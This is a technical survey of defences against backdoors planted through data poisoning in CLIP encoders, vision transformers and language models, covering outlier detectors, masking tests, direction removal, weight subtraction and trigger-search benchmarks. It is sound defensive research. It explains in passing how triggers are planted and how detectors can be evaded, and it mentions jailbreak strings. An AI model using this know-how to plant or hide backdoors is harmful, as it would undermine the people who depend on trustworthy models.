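To raise the average similarity to 0.78, a would have to be about 1.76. The patch would then contribute more to the embedding than everything else in the photograph. There is no obvious reason for an encoder to give a small checkerboard that much weight unless its training rewarded it for doing so, as the poisoned captions did.

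Carlini and Terzis found that the probability of two images getting the same label rose exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. If all patched images have nearly the same embedding, a classifier will probably give them all the same label, though the score can't be used to predict which one.

Both averages come from the backdoored encoder, so the comparison lacks a clean encoder as a reference. A large or garish overlay might make even a clean encoder produce similar embeddings for any two photographs. For this checkerboard, though, the models from weaker attacks can partly fill that role. Some of them had scores near zero despite patched images in their training data, including those trained with 75 images that had the patch in random places. A completely clean encoder therefore seems unlikely to give a much higher score. A low score is less informative than a high one, because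 some attacks work without producing such tight clusters.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP's training data

Someone who has CLIP's training data but doesn't know the trigger can't compute the backdoor z-score. Spectral signatures would not help much either, because captions don't sort the images into classes, and treating the whole dataset as one class makes the poisoned share tiny.

In the backdoored encoder, the average patched embedding has a length of 0.88 and the average ordinary embedding has a length of 0.32, so the two are at most 1.2 apart. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, they add at most 0.0001 × 1.2², or about 0.00014, to the variance along the line between the averages. The ordinary embeddings have a total variance of about 0.9, or 0.0009 per dimension if they have 1,024 dimensions. The poisoned images therefore add less than a sixth of the variance of an average direction,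 and the top singular direction would almost certainly reflect an ordinary difference between images.

A defender could instead look only at pictures with "banana" in the caption, where 300 poisoned ones might be a sizeable share. But they would have to repeat this for every word an attacker might have chosen.

Huang and colleagues report that detectors designed for supervised learning can fail on CLIP, and recommend examining each image's local neighbourhood in the embedding space instead. They found that poisoned images have sparse neighbourhoods, meaning their nearest neighbours are farther away than usual.

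Patched images cluster tightly, but a poisoned picture's neighbourhood looks dense only if the search includes enough other poisoned pictures. If the defender searches all 3 million pictures, each poisoned one has 299 others close by. A random sample of 10,000 will usually contain only one or two poisoned pictures, so their nearest neighbours are mostly clean pictures. These are far away because the patch has pulled the poisoned embedding out of the region where ordinary pictures lie.

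The simplest of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the picture's neighbourhood with those of its neighbours. Let k-dist(q) be the distance from picture q to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q. A picture in a neighbourhood as dense as its neighbours' scores about 1. If a patched dog has to go a distance of 0.9 to find its 16th neighbour, while each of those neighbours only has to go 0.3, the dog scores 3. Comparing neighbourhoods is better than using the distance alone, because some kinds of picture are rarer than others. A photograph of an unusual insect may be far from its neighbours, but if they are equally far from theirs, it will still score about 1.

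A more elaborate score, dimensionality-aware outlier detection, allows for the shape of the data around each picture. Embeddings have many coordinates, but the pictures in one region may vary in only a few independent ways. The local intrinsic dimensionality estimates that number from how quickly neighbours accumulate as the search radius grows:

LID(o) = −[ (1/k) Σₚ log( dist(o, p) / k-dist(o) ) ]⁻¹

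where p runs over the neighbours of o. The outlier score then raises each ratio of distances to this power:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σₒ ( k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) )^LID(o)

The exponent turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. Multiplying a radius by 1.5 multiplies the volume it encloses by 2.25 (1.5²) in two dimensions, but by about 58 (1.5¹⁰) in ten. The same ratio of distances is therefore a much bigger anomaly in ten-dimensional data than in two-dimensional data.

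Huang and colleagues plotted this score for eight attacks on Conceptual Captions, with triggers that included a patch, a blended overlay, a photo filter, a pattern of stripes and a slight warping of the whole image. They describe the detection as highly accurate, and estimate that cleaning a dataset of this size takes 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. The score doesn't use the trigger's appearance, so it can cover such different attacks.

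Almost all of the flagged pictures were clean, even though the ranking was accurate. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the data before retraining discarded about 300,000 pictures. The dataset contained only about 300 poisoned pictures, so at most about one in 1,000 of the discarded ones was poisoned. This is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, since accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, but being flagged would be poor grounds for accusing whoever posted a particular picture.

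The method also depends on poisoning being rare. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, a poisoning rate of 0.01% gives about one poisoned picture, and 0.1% gives about ten. At 5%, there would be about 500, so with k = 16, all 16 of a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours could be poisoned too, and its neighbourhood would look dense instead of sparse. The defender could increase k or use a smaller sample, but would need some idea of the poisoning rate to choose well. Spectral signatures have the opposite weakness, since they work only if the poisoned share is large enough to affect the top direction.

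### A pattern that no attacker planted

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. The near-identical birthday cake pictures described earlier, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", were among the highest-scoring. The 798 copies make up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than twice the share of poisoned pictures in the original patch attack.

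Linking these pictures to their caption lowers the loss just as it would in an attack, so a detector that looks for traces of this link can't distinguish an attacker from a careless website. The defender has to look at the pictures and find out where they came from.

It is less certain how far the cakes behave like a backdoor. The evidence is that the reconstructed trigger patterns often work, but image models are generally vulnerable to patterns optimised to fool them, even when the training data contains nothing unusual. It would help to reconstruct patterns in the same way for many captions that appear only once. If those patterns needed to be much larger or worked much less often, the repeated cakes would probably explain the difference. Otherwise, the high success rates might be only weak evidence that the cakes behave like a backdoor.

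### Masking one image step by step

Spectral signatures and local outlier scores both need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished encoder usually doesn't have. That person may only want to know whether an incoming image carries a trigger.

*BackdoorIDS* needs only the image and the encoder. It assumes that a working trigger dominates the embedding. As more of a triggered image is masked, its embedding should therefore change little until the mask hides enough of the trigger, and then jump. An ordinary image's embedding should change gradually.

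The detector divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of tiles and masks them one at a time in random order, keeping the first three quarters of the sequence. It computes an embedding at each stage, then multiplies the average cosine distance between the first five by a constant (50 for CLIP, 5 for smaller encoders trained from scratch) to get a radius. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN links embeddings that lie within this radius of one another. If they form more than one cluster, the detector flags the image.

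Suppose the first five embeddings of a patched dog image are 0.001 apart on average. The radius is then 0.05, so a jump of 0.4 when the mask covers the patch creates a second cluster. If the first five embeddings of an ordinary dog image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, and the same jump wouldn't split the sequence. The jump needed to create a second cluster therefore depends on how stable that image's embedding was at the beginning.

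The researchers tested it on four attacks, one of them with two kinds of encoder. In each test set, 5% of the images carried a trigger.

| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | 97.00% | 23.78% |

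In all five tests, it caught more triggered images than DeDe, the detector based on reconstructing images. The biggest difference was on BadVision, where DeDe caught 7% of triggered images. BadVision spreads its trigger over the whole image, so a method that only looked for a small suspicious region would also have trouble detecting it.

The false alarms are a serious problem. With the vision transformer, only about one flagged image in six carries a trigger, even though the test set has a far higher share of triggered images than most users would see. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, only about one flagged image in 270 would carry one. Refusing to classify flagged images cut BadCLIP's attack success rate from 99.99% to 4.12%, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 61.39% to 46.92%.

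Some of these false alarms may come from photographs with one small subject on a plain background. In a photograph of a bird against an empty sky, for example, covering the bird changes the embedding much more than covering a tile of sky. The detector would then be responding to any small feature that dominates the embedding, with or without a backdoor. Comparing false-alarm rates between these photographs and busier scenes would test this.

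For Drupe, the attack with the lowest detection rate, triggers worked on 89.51% of the images the detector caught but only 48.98% of those it missed. A patch probe should detect a visible patch whether or not it changes the answer. The pattern of misses is more encouraging because it suggests that the masking test is more sensitive to the trigger's effect, which is what the defender cares about.

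*BackdoorIDS* examines one image at a time, so it makes no direct assumption about the poisoning rate. It does assume that the trigger dominates the embedding, and whether this holds may depend on the attack. In all the tested attacks, the attacker controlled training and could therefore give the trigger a very strong effect. An attacker who only poisons data may not be able to do this. In the simple calculation for Carlini and Terzis's attack, the patch contributed 1.76 times as much to the embedding as the rest of the photograph. At that ratio, masking the dog would still move the embedding noticeably. The first five embeddings would be farther apart and the radius larger, so the eventual jump would be harder to detect.

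Detection also depends on image quality. For BadCLIP with the vision transformer, the detector stopped working once JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

### Comparing an image with paraphrases of its caption

CLIP offers another way to test a single image, because its text encoder can be used to find what the image resembles. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a backdoor links the trigger to particular wording more than to a concept.

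For example, a photograph of a banana might have a similarity of 0.30 to "A photo of a banana" and 0.28 to a paraphrase such as "A picture showing a yellow tropical fruit". A patched photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.35 to the first caption and 0.12 to the paraphrase. Zero-shot classification using the first caption would label both images "banana", with higher confidence for the dog. The two images can be told apart by how much the similarity drops with the paraphrase, which is 0.02 for the banana and 0.23 for the dog.

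Subspace Detection generates many paraphrases of the caption that the model predicts for an image, because a single paraphrase could match the image poorly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The embeddings of these paraphrases define a low-dimensional subspace that approximates the region where captions about that concept lie. The method searches this subspace for the part that best separates benign from poisoned images, then measures the test image's distance from that part. If the distance is large, it marks the image as poisoned. Song and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier detectors on several datasets.

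Subspace Detection should not flag a patched dog image that still matches "A photo of a dog" and its paraphrases, even if a probe could find the patch. The method therefore tests for something closer to a false association than to the visibility of a patch. A patch probe can't make this distinction, because it uses only image embeddings. However, Subspace Detection can't be used on an image encoder without a matching text encoder.

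Like the masking test, this test doesn't require a particular poisoning rate, but it does assume that the attacker's association fails to spread to other ways of expressing the target concept. Carlini and Terzis used varied captions in their attack, but chose ones that contained the name of the target class, so paraphrases that avoid the name could still expose such an attack. An attacker who knew about the test might add captions with synonyms, descriptions and translations, so that the trigger matched the whole region. That would probably take more poisoned examples, since each wording would need enough of them to affect training.

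*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2025), which describes an earlier test, found that the embeddings of backdoored images are insensitive to changes in the text describing a class, whether the changes make the description better or worse. Subspace Detection instead relies on triggered images being unusually sensitive to changes in wording. Both findings could be true if the trigger is linked mainly to the class name. Changing the rest of the description would then make little difference, but a paraphrase that left out the name, such as "banana", would break the match. Testing the same triggered images with and without the class name in the text would test this explanation.

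## Interventions: does the model use the direction the probe finds?

A high score on the patch probe shows that the embeddings contain information about the patch, but not that the model uses that information. The defender trains the probe separately, and the model doesn't use the probe to produce its answers.

Belinkov (2022) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research, that a probe finds a correlation between a representation and a property, but the model may ignore that property when it produces an answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing properties such as part of speech from the internal states of BERT, a language model, and measuring how much worse it became at predicting missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on it.

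To test whether a backdoored model uses the direction that distinguishes patched images, researchers can remove that direction and see whether the attacker's answer disappears. They can also add it to unpatched images and see whether the attacker's answer appears.

### Removing and adding a direction

If r̂ is a direction of length 1, removing it from an embedding z gives

z′ = z − (r̂ · z) r̂

The product r̂ · z measures how far z extends along r̂. Subtracting (r̂ · z) r̂ from z makes this product zero for every image, so a classifier can't learn anything from that direction. Adding the direction means replacing z with z + a r̂, where a sets the size of the change.

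If r̂ points along the difference of means, removing it gives the patched and unpatched groups the same average, and the best that logistic regression can then do is give every image a probability of 50%. Removing the direction of a logistic regression probe's weights doesn't guarantee this, because the weights may tilt away from the shift that the patch causes. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until a new probe failed.

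The three coordinates in the earlier invented encoder were the score for "cat", the score for "banana" and a value that the classifier doesn't use. The unpatched cat was at (0.9, 0.3, 0) and the patched cat at (0.3, 0.9, 0.2). A probe that uses only the third coordinate separates the two perfectly. But setting that coordinate to zero moves the patched cat to (0.3, 0.9, 0), and the classifier still labels it "banana", so the backdoor doesn't depend on the direction this probe found.

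Suppose the defender instead removes the direction of the whole shift, (−0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Both cats move to (0.616, 0.584, 0.095), and the classifier labels both "cat". A real banana at (0.3, 0.9, 0) moves to (0.584, 0.616, −0.095). The classifier still labels it "banana", but that label's lead over "cat" falls from 0.6 to about 0.03. The attack no longer works, but the classifier barely separates cats from bananas, so the defender should also check how well it recognises real members of the target class.

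Removing any direction loses some information, so the usual control is to remove a random one. In 512 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/512 of the squared length of the patch's shift on average, so removing it should leave the attack almost intact. If the defender adds a direction instead, the random vector should be as long as the patch's shift, because a big enough push in any direction will change some answers. The defender should then count only the answers that change to the target class.

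Removing a random direction is a weak control, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. A harder test would be to remove the direction that a harmless control patch produces, or one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes.

If a linear classifier works directly on the embedding, the defender can calculate the effect without an experiment. Removing r̂ changes the banana score minus the cat score by

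−(r̂ · z) × ((w_t − w_y) · r̂)

This is zero if r̂ is perpendicular to w_t − w_y. Interventions are more useful inside the network, where the effect of later layers is hard to calculate by hand.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports the most direct test on images. The test used supervised ViT-B/16 image classifiers, which have 12 layers, rather than CLIP models. Other researchers had trained these classifiers on three sets of small labelled images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) after poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

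A vision transformer represents each tile of the image as a vector, called a token, and every layer adds another vector to each token. An extra class token gathers information from the tiles, and the final prediction depends only on the class token's value after the last layer. The class token therefore plays much the same role as an embedding.

For each layer l, the researchers computed the average difference between triggered and clean versions of the same images:

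r_l = (1/n) Σᵢ (x*ᵢ,l − xᵢ,l)

Here xᵢ,l is the model's internal state for clean image i at layer l, and x*ᵢ,l is the state for its triggered copy. The formula is the difference of means described earlier. It was computed once for the class token alone and once for all tokens together.

They then added r_l to clean images at a single layer and subtracted it from triggered ones. For the summary results, they used the layer where the effect rose most compared with the layer before. They also removed the direction permanently by editing the weights:

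W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Here r̂ᵀW is the part of a layer's output along r̂. The researchers made this edit to every matrix that writes to the tokens, so no layer could put the direction back.

The averages below cover the 33 models with an initial attack success rate of at least 90%.

| Intervention | Clean images classified as the target | Triggered images classified as the target | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
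|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 97.7% | 2.1% | 82.8% |
| Add or subtract, class token only | 67.6% | — | 21.3% | — |
| Add or subtract, all tokens | 93.7% | — | 53.8% | — |
| Remove from the weights | — | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.0% |

The fourth column is important because a model that could no longer classify images well would also have a low attack success rate. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, removing the direction of a small patch trigger cut attack success from 78.7% to 0%. The share of patched images classified correctly rose from 18.7% to 80.7%, almost as high as the 81.8% for clean images. The main exception was a blended overlay, which still worked 53.9% of the time after the removal on the same dataset and at the same poisoning rate.

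Removing one direction usually stopped the attack and let the model recognise what was in the picture. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the model uses the direction.

However, overall clean accuracy can hide damage to the target class. A model with 100 classes could stop recognising one of them entirely and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. The detailed results include precision and recall, which must refer to the target class. For TrojanNN, another patch attack, recall on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning fell from 90% to 0%. The edited model never gave the target answer, even for real members of the target class, so its attack success rate had to be zero. The direction probably represented the target class more than the presence of the patch.

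The damage was smaller in other models. For the patch whose figure fell from 78.7% to 0%, recall fell from 91% to 70%. For TrojanNN on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, recall fell only from 92% to 88%. So some directions seem fairly specific to the trigger, while others mix the trigger with the target class, as in the invented example with real bananas.

The main results don't include a random-direction control. It would probably have added little to the removal results, since removing one random direction among hundreds should hardly affect the attack. A more interesting test for the addition results would be to add the average shift caused by a control patch. If that shift sent few clean images to the target class, the effect would be specific to the trigger.

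### Patches and subtler triggers

The earliest layer at which adding the direction sends clean images to the target class depends on the trigger. For fixed patterns, such as patches and blended overlays, adding the all-token vector worked from the earliest layers. In an early layer, each token still mostly represents its own tile of the image, so adding the average difference to the tokens under the patch is much like pasting the patch on the image. That would work for any successful patch attack, so it doesn't show that the network later represents the trigger as a single direction.

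The class token is a better indicator of what the network does with the trigger. Adding the direction there had little effect in early layers, then became effective over two or three layers. This change happened in earlier layers for subtler triggers than for fixed patterns. The subtler triggers included WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. For SSBA, the change happened at about layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets.

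The researchers found a similar difference when they fine-tuned two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S. With a patch trigger, steering the class token worked only in the last few layers, while with WaNet it worked from around the middle. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average of all its tokens instead. They suggest that a subtle trigger changes every tile a little, so each token can detect it separately, while the network has to locate a patch.

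A defender who applies the patch probe to the class token halfway through the network might find a direction that doesn't affect the model's answer when changed at that layer, even though the backdoor works. The final embedding is a safer place to test for a patch.

The researchers also looked for backdoors without using any images, by checking whether the classifier's weights for one class line up unusually well with the weights of the early layers. This easily detected WaNet and BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, but it did not work at all on patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

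In another experiment, the researchers made small changes to triggered images, optimised only to change the model's answer, without using the backdoor direction. In later layers, these changes consistently moved the class token backwards along that direction, and about 20% to 50% of the images returned to their original class. This suggests that the model uses the direction, although any change that makes the target class less likely might have a similar effect this late in the network.

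### Removing parts of the weight change

*ProjLens* tests the weights of the projector, the small network between the image encoder and the language model. Its researchers subtracted the weights before poisoned fine-tuning from those after it. They did this for each of the projector's two layers, then split the resulting change, ΔW, into components:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each component responds to the input along one direction, vᵢ, and changes the output along another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The researchers removed the strongest components and measured the quality of the model's answers, apparently on triggered images. They measured accuracy for the refusal backdoor and the share of harmless answers for the harmful-requests backdoor. For the other two backdoors, they used CIDEr, which scores a caption by its similarity to captions written by people.

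| Backdoor | Before removal | Strongest component of layer 1 removed | Strongest component of layer 2 removed | Best result, up to five removed | Backdoored model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Added sentence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Pink elephant | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests | 28.9% | 86.9% | 37.9% | 86.9% | 99.2% |

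The researchers conclude that the parts of the weight change that matter for the backdoor are in a few components. The results for refusal and harmful requests support this well, but the other two results are much weaker. Removing components barely helped against the added sentence, whose trigger, a green square, was one of the closest things in the study to a checkerboard patch. The caption scores also can't be used to distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage to the captions. Attack success rates after each removal would have been more informative.

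They also tried the reverse for the refusal backdoor by adding components to the clean projector. Adding the strongest component of each layer caused no refusals, but adding the strongest three from each layer gave an attack success rate of 75.4%.

Most of the weight change had no such simple structure. The strongest component accounted for less than half of the change for the harmful-requests backdoor and about a fifth for the others. Since the fine-tuning data was mostly clean, the strongest components probably also include some ordinary learning. *ProjLens* does not compare them with random components of the same strength, so it's hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from undoing the fine-tuning in general.

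The researchers also looked for individual neurons that responded only to the trigger. For the refusal backdoor, they measured each neuron's average activity and how often it was active, and found almost identical distributions for clean and triggered images. They concluded that the projector has no dedicated trigger neurons. But the distributions might also match if the trigger made one neuron more active and another less active by the same amount. Comparing each neuron's activity on clean and triggered images would be a more sensitive test.

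### A direction that clean images share

The experiments on vision transformers compare two images in one model. *ProjLens* also runs each image through both the clean and the backdoored projector, then subtracts the clean output from the backdoored output to show how fine-tuning moved the image's vectors.

Clean and triggered images moved in nearly the same direction. The similarity between the two groups' main directions was 92.4% for the refusal backdoor and above 99% for the other three. The researchers also translated the refusal backdoor's direction into words that the language model associates with it, which included "I" and "m", the beginning of "I'm sorry". On clean images, the model's probability of giving the refusal, averaged over the words of the response, rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, but the model still answered those images normally.

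So it may be wrong to imagine a backdoor as a direction that only patched images have. Suppose fine-tuning moves an image x by an amount s(x) along a direction v. In the backdoored model, the difference between a patched image and its original is then

(difference in the clean model) + (s(patched) − s(original)) v

If unpatched and patched images move by the same amount, the shift cancels out and a patch probe can't detect it. If unpatched images move by 3 and patched ones by 5, the probe detects only the difference of 2. The model might refuse whenever the shift exceeds 4. Every image would then be shifted along the direction, and the trigger would only push the image over the threshold.

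Removing v completely would also change the embeddings of unpatched images. A defender with a reference model could notice the shift of 3 without the trigger by comparing the two models on ordinary photographs. The patch probe doesn't make this comparison because it uses only one model at a time.

Poisoning apparently pushed some unpatched images towards the target class too in the CIFAR-100 vision transformer with the small patch and 5% poisoning. Only 57.6% of the clean test images that the model assigned to the target class belonged there. After the researchers removed the backdoor direction, the figure was 97.2%.

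The ordinary fine-tuning examples could also have caused the shared drift, by moving every image in a similar direction. The fairer reference suggested earlier, a projector trained on those examples alone, would help here too. The refusal words suggest that the poisoned examples contributed, but the researchers report those words for only one backdoor.

The researchers propose that clean and triggered images differ because the trigger changes the length of the encoder's vectors. As evidence, they report that longer vectors moved farther, with a correlation above 0.95. But almost any change to a roughly linear network moves longer inputs farther, so this correlation would probably appear without a backdoor. A better test would be to lengthen the vectors of unpatched images and see whether the model starts refusing.

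### Which parts of CLIP respond to the trigger

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of the image encoder that a backdoor changes, rather than for a direction. In a vision transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. The embedding can be written as a sum of contributions from every head and MLP.

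He et al. found that local patches mainly affect attention heads, while changes to the whole image mainly affect MLPs. The affected heads were concentrated in the last layer, and the affected MLPs were spread over several late layers. This fits the vision transformer results, where a patch's direction in the class token became effective in a later layer than a subtle trigger's. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location.

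The same sum could make a patch probe more informative. If cₖ is the contribution of component k, then the probe's score is

w · z + b = Σₖ w · cₖ + b

A defender could therefore calculate how much each component contributes to the probe's score. If the same components raise both that score on patched images and the similarity to "banana", that would be better evidence of a backdoor than the score alone.

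Researchers have to change particular heads and measure the effect to confirm their role. He et al. used their findings to build defences that repair the affected heads' contributions or reject images that affect too many heads, and they report that these defences are effective.

Comparison with a model that has no backdoor also helps. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned one CLIP-based classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images that included a patch attack, then used a method that describes in words what each attention head responds to. Adding the trigger to an image substantially changed these descriptions in the backdoored model but left them largely the same in the clean one. This suggests that poisoning makes the patch change the concepts that the heads represent.

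*GARD* (2026) found a similar split between local and global triggers by searching for changes to clean images that would set off a backdoor. The researchers optimised either a faint change to the whole image or a 32 by 32 pixel patch in the centre. On BadVision, whose trigger is spread over the whole image, the faint change raised the probability of the target class by 30.61 percentage points and the patch raised it by 0.03. On BadCLIP, whose trigger is local, the patch raised the probability by 3.43 points and the faint change raised it by 0.11. BadVision and BadCLIP also differ in other ways, so the form of the trigger may not be the only reason for the split.

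### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

The work on directions edits internal states, or removes one direction from what the layers write. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, edited all the weights by first making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's answer and recorded how the weights changed. They then subtracted a multiple of that change from the backdoored model:

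τ = θ_stronger − θ_backdoored

θ_cleaned = θ_backdoored − ατ

Here θ is all the model's weights, and α controls how much of the change to subtract. The researchers chose α by trying different values on a validation set. If the change is mainly what the model needs for the backdoor, subtracting it should remove the backdoor and leave most other abilities intact.

One experiment used fine-tuning on 500,000 captioned images to plant backdoors in trained CLIP models. The results below are for the larger of two models, ViT-L/14, on zero-shot ImageNet classification. The BadCLIP attack uses a patch optimised for CLIP.

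| Method | Ordinary patch: clean accuracy | Ordinary patch: attack success | BadCLIP: clean accuracy | BadCLIP: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89% | 99.93% | 74.83% | 99.97% |
| CleanCLIP, 100,000 clean pairs | 68.99% | 1.38% | 70.56% | 73.63% |
| Gradient ascent, 1,500 triggered pairs | 74.08% | 0.00% | 73.20% | 0.02% |
| Subtraction, 1,500 triggered pairs | 74.16% | 0.14% | 72.67% | 0.14% |
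| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | 74.26% | 15.28% | — | — |

Subtraction removed both backdoors almost completely with little loss of accuracy. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on triggered pairs, worked about as well here, but accuracy often dropped sharply if training went on too long.

CleanCLIP doesn't use the trigger, so the first three rows don't compare defenders with the same information. To test subtraction without the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues first reconstructed one by searching for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings. After subtraction, the ordinary patch still worked on 15.28% of images. The search can't find BadCLIP's trigger, so this method couldn't be applied to BadCLIP.

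These success rates also cover only one way of using the encoder. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a CLIP backdoor through the output the attack was designed for, while a deployed system may use a different one.

The most interesting result for the patch probe is that a weight change computed from one model largely disabled the backdoor in another. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed the weight change τ for a backdoored ImageNet model and subtracted it from a model for SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs. Both models had the same patch trigger but different target classes. Attack success on SUN397 fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.76% to 69.29%.

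Subtracting τ stopped an attack with a different target, which should not have happened if τ had contained only the ImageNet target class. So the method probably does not work just by preventing the model from giving one answer, though that seems to have happened with TrojanNN on CIFAR-100. Subtracting τ must have affected how the model handles the patch itself.

The subtraction could have disabled the backdoor in two ways. The cleaned encoder might no longer register the patch, or it might still register the patch without the answer changing. Training a patch probe before and after the subtraction would distinguish these. If the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, the encoder would have lost the information a linear probe needs to detect the patch. If accuracy stayed at 98%, the patch would still be detectable even though the backdoor was gone. The second outcome seems quite possible,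 because in Bansal and colleagues' experiments a trigger still moved the embeddings farther than it did in a clean encoder, even after fine-tuning had reduced its success rate to zero.

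## Where the probe misses or misleads

A patch probe can only test a patch that someone already suspects, so a defender who tests a patch of black and white stripes learns very little about a checkerboard patch.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Nobody can try every patch, because a square of 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white, can form 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. The search is easier in language models, where a one-token trigger must be in the model's vocabulary and a defender can try every token, but the results are mixed even there.

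*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, and others make it label harmful prompts "safe" or write negatively. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

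The simplest search was the most successful. It attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The researchers put the trigger on the list of candidates and placed every candidate in the position the trigger had during training. A real search would eventually reach a one-token trigger such as "pls", but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, which is too many to try.

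When the trigger didn't rank first, it was often because many other tokens worked too. In one model with a refusal backdoor, the median random token had an attack success rate of 53%. In a model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway. An image encoder would be suspicious for the same reason if dozens of arbitrary patches made it encode dogs as bananas, even if the defender never identified the attacker's patch.

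A gradient-based search, which repeatedly swapped tokens in a suffix to make the unwanted behaviour more likely, never recovered a trigger. Instead, it found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to stop refusing requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

One of their measures did help distinguish triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how strongly a behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the weights that normally produce it, and compares the estimates with and without a candidate token. Planted triggers usually weakened this dependence more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only the candidates that cut it to 80% or less removed most of the false leads and almost none of the triggers. In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-based search.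 However, the paper's methods set the cut-off at 70% but its main comparison uses 80%, so the measure needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

### Does the defender need to know what the attacker wants?

The LessWrong post also argues more generally that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because ordinary models are full of rules that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and mechanically this is much like a trigger. A search for any input that sharply changes the output would therefore turn up many harmless examples, including CLIP's response to a red circle, described earlier.

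Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) takes the opposite position, that a useful detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present the scanner behind this claim in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a defender can get the model to repeat some of them. The scanner then reconstructs the trigger, using the unusual patterns that triggers cause in the model's attention and output probabilities.

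The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bullwinkel and colleagues look for traces of how the backdoor got into the model, and "Respond Spanish:" would not necessarily leave the same traces. But according to Hughes and colleagues, the scanner assumes that every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed trigger phrase. It also needs a model that can write out what it has memorised. An image encoder only outputs embeddings, so a defender can't extract the poisoned training images by prompting it.

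### Reconstructing a trigger from an image model

Pixel values can change by small amounts, which gives defenders of image models an advantage. A defender can start with random noise and use the model's gradients to adjust it until applying it to most photographs makes the model label them "banana". The defender then repeats this for every other class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, that class may be the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is the best-known method of this kind.

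The probe's main problem is that image models are vulnerable to patterns nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows Neural Cleanse reconstructing a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that no attacker had planted. The pattern looked like an airplane, so the model's answer was reasonable.

Their remedy is to use a repaired copy of the suspect model in place of a reference encoder. They fine-tune the copy on a small set of trusted images in a way that should disable a backdoor, then search for a pattern that changes the suspect model's answer while the copy still answers correctly. An airplane-like pattern should cause errors in both models, while a planted trigger should cause them only in the suspect one.

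A high patch-probe score on a reconstructed pattern is weak evidence of a backdoor. The search picks the pattern because it changes the classifier's answer, and with a linear classifier, a changed answer already guarantees a good deal of separability between embeddings of the same image with and without the pattern. A defender could reconstruct a pattern for a clean encoder in the same way, and a probe would detect that one too. The pattern's size and whether it still works on a repaired copy of the encoder would be more informative than the probe's score.

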